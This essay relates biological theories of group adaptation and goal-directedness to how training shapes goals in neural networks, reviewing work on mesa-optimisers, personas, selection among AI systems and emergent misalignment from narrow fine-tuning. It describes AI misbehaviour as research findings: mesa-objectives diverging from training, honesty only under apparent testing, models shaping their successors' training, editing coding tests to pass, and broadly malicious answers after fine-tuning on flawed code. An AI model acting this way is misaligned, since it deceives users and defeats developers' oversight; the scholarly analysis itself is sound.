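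Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out when natural selection designs groups in this stronger sense. They borrowed the economic definition of an agent, which has a set of possible strategies and an objective that scores each one. They treated a group as the agent, its traits as the strategy and its expected reproductive success as the objective. They looked for six mathematical links between natural selection and maximising that objective. One link is that if selection has stopped and no new variant could spread, every group must already be as successful as it can be.

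| Members of the group | Links that hold |
|---|---|
| Genetically identical | 6 |
| Different, but with equal expected reproduction | 4 |
| Different, and competing to reproduce | 0 |

Suppressing competition is not quite enough, because improving a group may require several members to change at once. Suppose a new trait helps a group of four only if all four members have it, and a single carrier makes the group slightly worse off. In clonal groups, all four members carry the trait if any does, so the trait spreads. If the members differ, a rare carrier almost always lives with three non-carriers, so the trait disappears.

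Researchers are still discussing the exact conditions. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines them and points out that the links can be understood in two ways with different implications. The 2009 theory also assumes that groups have no classes, such as queens and workers, although insect colonies are the best candidates for group adaptation. Twyman and Gardner have since developed a version for species that always live in such colonies, in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (2025).

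A training run fails Gardner and Grafen's test if we apply it literally, because a run has no selection between networks, and circuits that grow at different rates do not have equal fitness. But the test exists because members of a group can gain at the group's expense, and no separate part of a network can do this under exact gradient flow. Training therefore optimises the whole network without selection among networks. The benefit to the whole is not accidental, because every weight changes according to its effect on the network's loss.

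Training shares the weakness of groups with suppressed competition. If a circuit consists of two weights in a row and both are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to each is zero, so training changes neither weight, even if raising both together would lower the loss.

Gardner and Grafen also argue that mechanisms for suppressing conflict, such as worker honeybees policing one another, cannot be group adaptations, because they have to exist before the group can evolve as a unit. In a network, the developers supply this mechanism from outside when they define a single loss.

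### Unity of purpose

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that biologists may treat something as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, which for an evolved being means that its traits all serve the goal of enhancing fitness. Organisms generally meet this condition, while genes and groups do so less readily.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes animals whose traits do not all serve the same goal. In male fruit flies with a certain variant of the X chromosome, genes on the X destroy the sperm that carry a Y chromosome, leaving the fly with far fewer sperm. The fly's mating behaviour serves its own reproduction, but its sperm production serves the X chromosome. An ant infected with a liver fluke forages as usual by day but climbs a blade of grass every evening, where a sheep, the fluke's next host,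 may eat it. A biologist who treated either animal as a fully unified agent would misunderstand it.

A network's shared loss removes most conflicts of this kind, so a network can have unity of purpose in Okasha's evolutionary sense. But unity is a condition for treating something as an agent, and it does not show that the thing represents a goal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model that had only learned to predict text and was continuing a story. In the story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, so he writes a lukewarm reference. All the model's weights were trained on one loss, yet the model produced two characters with conflicting goals.

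### Three expectations

If circuits are the units of selection, we might expect a model to have many separate tendencies, each tied to the situations where its circuit lowered the loss. For example, a circuit for apologising might grow because apologies score well in customer service, without making the model apologetic elsewhere.

But competition among circuits can also produce a general tendency. Suppose that there are ten equally common tasks and that the output on each should be 1. A general circuit of strength *g* acts on every task, and ten narrow circuits of strength *n* act on one task each. If the loss is the average of ½(1 − *g* − *n*)² over the tasks, and *e* is the remaining error, the growth law gives

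dg/dt = 2ge  and  dn/dt = 0.2ne

The general circuit grows at ten times the percentage rate of each narrow circuit because it reduces the error on all ten tasks. If every circuit starts at 0.01, the general one ends at about 0.98 and each narrow one at less than 0.02.

If training covers only one of the tasks, the general circuit and that task's narrow circuit grow at the same percentage rate, so their starting strengths determine the outcome:

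| General circuit at start | Narrow circuit at start | General circuit at end | Change on the nine untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.91 | +0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | +0.08 |

Selection acts on circuits in both cases, but in one the model's behaviour changes almost everywhere, while in the other it changes very little outside the trained task.

If we regard the whole network as a unit that adjusts to a shared loss, we can expect its parts to work together. But they may support different goals in different situations if the loss rewards that. For example, training a model to write speeches for both sides of a debate does not reward it for favouring either side.

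If developers choose among whole models, we can expect dispositions that get models chosen, above all good performance on the developers' tests. A model that is honest in general would get the same score as one that is honest only when a question looks like a test. Selection can also produce other goals as by-products if they correlate with the score. Muir's hens, for comparison, came to survive in shared cages although no hen needed to have the welfare of its cage as a goal.

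### Learned optimisers and reinforced habits

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the best-known account of how a trained network could acquire a goal. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through options for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it does not search for anything, even though somebody optimised it to keep water in the bottle.

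Gradient descent is an optimiser by this definition, and the network it produces may be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective as long as both lead to the same behaviour in training. In one of their examples, developers want clean floors, but the robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. The robot cleans well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

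On this account, a single network trained on a single loss can have a unified goal that differs from the loss. The account assumes that training produces an internal search, which a low loss cannot establish. It does not depend on selection among networks or on whether circuits count as reproducing.

Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, objects to assuming that a network trained by reinforcement learning will have reward as its goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and move it to the bin. The robot doesn't need to represent the reward for this to happen. Turner expects training to build up many such influences on decisions, each active in particular contexts.

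Turner's account resembles competition among circuits more than Hubinger and colleagues' account does, and it fits the formula for gradient updates well. But Turner does not rule out a network whose goal is reward. A network that represented its reward and acted to increase it would also score well, so the updates could strengthen that computation if it arose. The two accounts differ mainly on how general and unified learned goals are likely to be, and the update rule does not settle that question.

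### Personas

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic locate most goals in a character that a language model simulates, rather than in its circuits or the network as a whole. On their account, the model first learns from human writing to simulate many characters, or personas. Further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. Knowing what the Assistant is like should therefore help a user predict the system's behaviour.

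They call this the persona selection model, but personas do not leave offspring. The selection in question resembles the way a reader revises an opinion of a character after each page. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is honest with probability 98% and malicious with probability 2%. An honest assistant inserts a security flaw into code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example with a flaw, the odds of malicious to honest are

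(0.02 × 0.5) : (0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0100 : 0.0098

so the probability of malice is about 50%, and after a second example it is about 98%. If the user had asked for flawed code, an honest assistant would be as likely to write it as a malicious one, and the probability would stay at 2%. Marks and colleagues report that fine-tuning behaves in this way. Models that learn from insecure code often become malicious in general, but not when the prompts in the training data explicitly request insecure code.

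If fine-tuning revises the probabilities of a model's personas, the arithmetic is the same as for natural selection, where a type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness. This equation can therefore describe selection among personas, even though a persona is neither a set of weights nor a network. Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning does more than revise probabilities, since it also creates some new internal features.

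It is unclear how much of a system's behaviour its persona explains, and views range between two extremes. At one, the underlying network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals itself. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, the network might have learned a simple rule for switching between personas. For example, if developers train a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate a character who lies about them, or to switch, whenever they come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system would deceive users although no character in it was lying.

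There are two reasons to think that goals sit in personas. The personas exist before post-training starts, so adapting one is probably easier than building a new agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses. Post-training also consists almost entirely of conversations, which suit human-like characters. But networks can learn chess or Go from random starting weights without imitating human games, so any goal-directed behaviour they acquire cannot come from personas. Marks and colleagues accept that much longer post-training could produce more goal-directed behaviour that does not come from personas.

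One experiment shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete an unfinished user message that asked for a dice calculation if a coin landed heads and help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed a similar bias across 50 versions of the experiment, while the pretrained model it came from usually gave about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the network itself has preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters the network simulates.

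### Selfishness in populations of models

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) looks at competition among whole AI systems. He argues that these systems will meet Lewontin's conditions as companies and armies copy and modify the most successful ones. He expects competition to push these organisations to give their systems more autonomy, and he argues that the systems that spread will tend to deceive, gain power and put their own propagation ahead of human interests. He calls such systems selfish but does not claim that they must have conscious motives.

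Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?*, drawing on Godfrey-Smith's work, that evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it. They think selection among AI systems looks more like domestication, in which people can breed for docility and obedience. Even intense market competition need not favour selfish systems if customers want helpful ones. But they agree with Hendrycks that systems that reproduced without human supervision could become dangerous.

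Boudry and Friederich have the better argument about models that developers choose and copy, because MLS2 favours whatever trait leads to descendants, and developers can make helpfulness that trait. Their argument is weaker where developers cannot see the trait they want and have to rely on tests. It would also be weaker if models influenced their own descent. A model that helps write the training data or run the tests for its successor could increase its number of descendants, and a tendency to favour similar models could then spread without anyone intending it.

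Neither side's argument settles whether such a tendency would be a goal. Wheat spread across the world because farmers planted it, and it has no goals. A model could likewise have traits that lead companies to copy it, even if it doesn't represent its own copying.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The most relevant experiments are on emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that had security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

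Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the experiment with wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. A model that had learned bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

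Wang and colleagues also found it in reinforcement learning, when they rewarded the model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it can't pass on an author's character as a written answer might. They infer that a general bad character is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents one. Some of these models referred to themselves in their reasoning as a "bad boy" or as characters from well-known attempts to get around safety rules.

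To look for such a representation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a list, in this case of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each, which means adding some of that direction to the activity while the model runs. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest, which they called the toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

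In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this on four openly available models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one field, then collected 30 answers to each of eight unrelated questions. Another language model judged which answers were misaligned.

| Model | Medical training | Legal training | Security training |
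|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

After training on good answers from the same fields, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.42% of the time, or one answer in 240. Steering with a single feature raised the rate in an aligned version of Gemma 3 to 62%, well above what fine-tuning had achieved. Subtracting a feature lowered the rate in the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 to about 1%. To check whether steering with any feature would produce misaligned answers, Vetter and colleagues tried 50 randomly chosen features in each of three models. The highest rates for these features averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they had picked for their meaning.

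These results are good evidence that a small change in training can shift a disposition across a whole model, but weaker evidence that the model has one overall goal. Most answers in Vetter and colleagues' main test were not misaligned, and the three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of bad answer to the same prompt, from declarations of world domination to strict rules about gender. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also found that misalignment varied between questions. Internal activity recorded before the narrow fine-tuning predicted some of this variation, so part of the pattern predated the fine-tuning.

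The disposition is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by training the model further on 200 good examples. A test of single answers cannot show whether a model would work towards a harmful outcome over many steps and find another way if the first failed.

### What the experiments leave open about selection

Each of these broad shifts occurred within a single network. The researchers did not pick the most malicious of many models and train new ones from it, so a model-wide disposition can form without selection among models. In the reinforcement learning experiments, Wang and colleagues did choose the latest checkpoint that was still coherent, but that only determined when to stop training.

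The results do not show that circuits are the units of selection either. The calculation with general and narrow circuits predicts a broad shift if a general circuit is already strong, as it would be if pretraining had produced a circuit for malicious characters. But an account in which training adjusts the whole network by gradient descent on one loss uses the same equations, so it predicts the same shift. The features cannot be used to tell the two accounts apart, because many circuits can contribute to the same feature.

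A similar shift can occur without selection. Vetter and colleagues cite work in which narrow examples in a prompt were enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues describe persona directions that respond to instructions and examples in the prompt as well as to training. Prompting involves no selection because it changes no weights and creates no new models, so nothing grows or has descendants.

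The origin of the disposition is also partly unknown. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This fits the persona account, since an answer in the Assistant's voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the model's phrasing caused the difference.

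### From a level of selection to a goal

The level at which selection acts can explain why a trait persists, but not where a goal is represented or whether there is one. Suppose a company keeps only the models that hold users' attention longest. The same history of selection could produce any of four kinds of model. The winning model might simulate a character who craves attention, search for replies that prolong the conversation, or have hundreds of unrelated habits that happen to prolong it. Marks and colleagues suggest another possibility, in which a simple mechanism tries one persona after another until the user responds well, although none of the personas wants attention.

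Philosophers of biology separate several questions that people conflate here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what selection acts on, what gets copied, what has adaptations and what benefits. When a company copies whole models, the model may be both what selection acts on and what gets copied, while the company gets most of the benefit. These four questions are separate from the question of what the model represents.

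Okasha distinguishes the function of a behaviour from its goal. Some plankton move up and down each day in response to light. This probably helps them avoid predators, but they are guided by the light. If an experimenter changed the light without changing the danger, the plankton would still respond to the light. Similarly, a model that developers chose for solving users' problems could be guided by something that usually accompanies solving them, such as approval or passing tests.

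The criterion can also be missing from the animal altogether. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists may say that the workers want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha accepts this as a useful way to describe why the behaviour evolved, but he thinks the bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want such a thing. Even behaviour that looks planned can come from a simple rule. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach prey they can no longer see, but experiments found that they follow a rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

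Psychologists have a partial test for goals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it was acting from habit, and if it stops, its behaviour depended on wanting the food. A comparable test for an AI model would change only whether an outcome still served the supposed goal. For example, developers could tell a model that cheats on coding tests that its results no longer count, and see whether it still edits the tests. The model might stop only because it inferred that the user disapproved, so the developers would need several versions of the experiment.

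Okasha doubts that any behavioural test can be conclusive, because the same behaviour is compatible with many goals. He thinks the most promising basis for calling a process goal-directed is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. In the clearest cases, the system compares that state with its actual situation and acts to reduce the difference. Steering experiments show that certain features affect what a model does, but not yet that any of them represents an outcome the model compares with its present situation.
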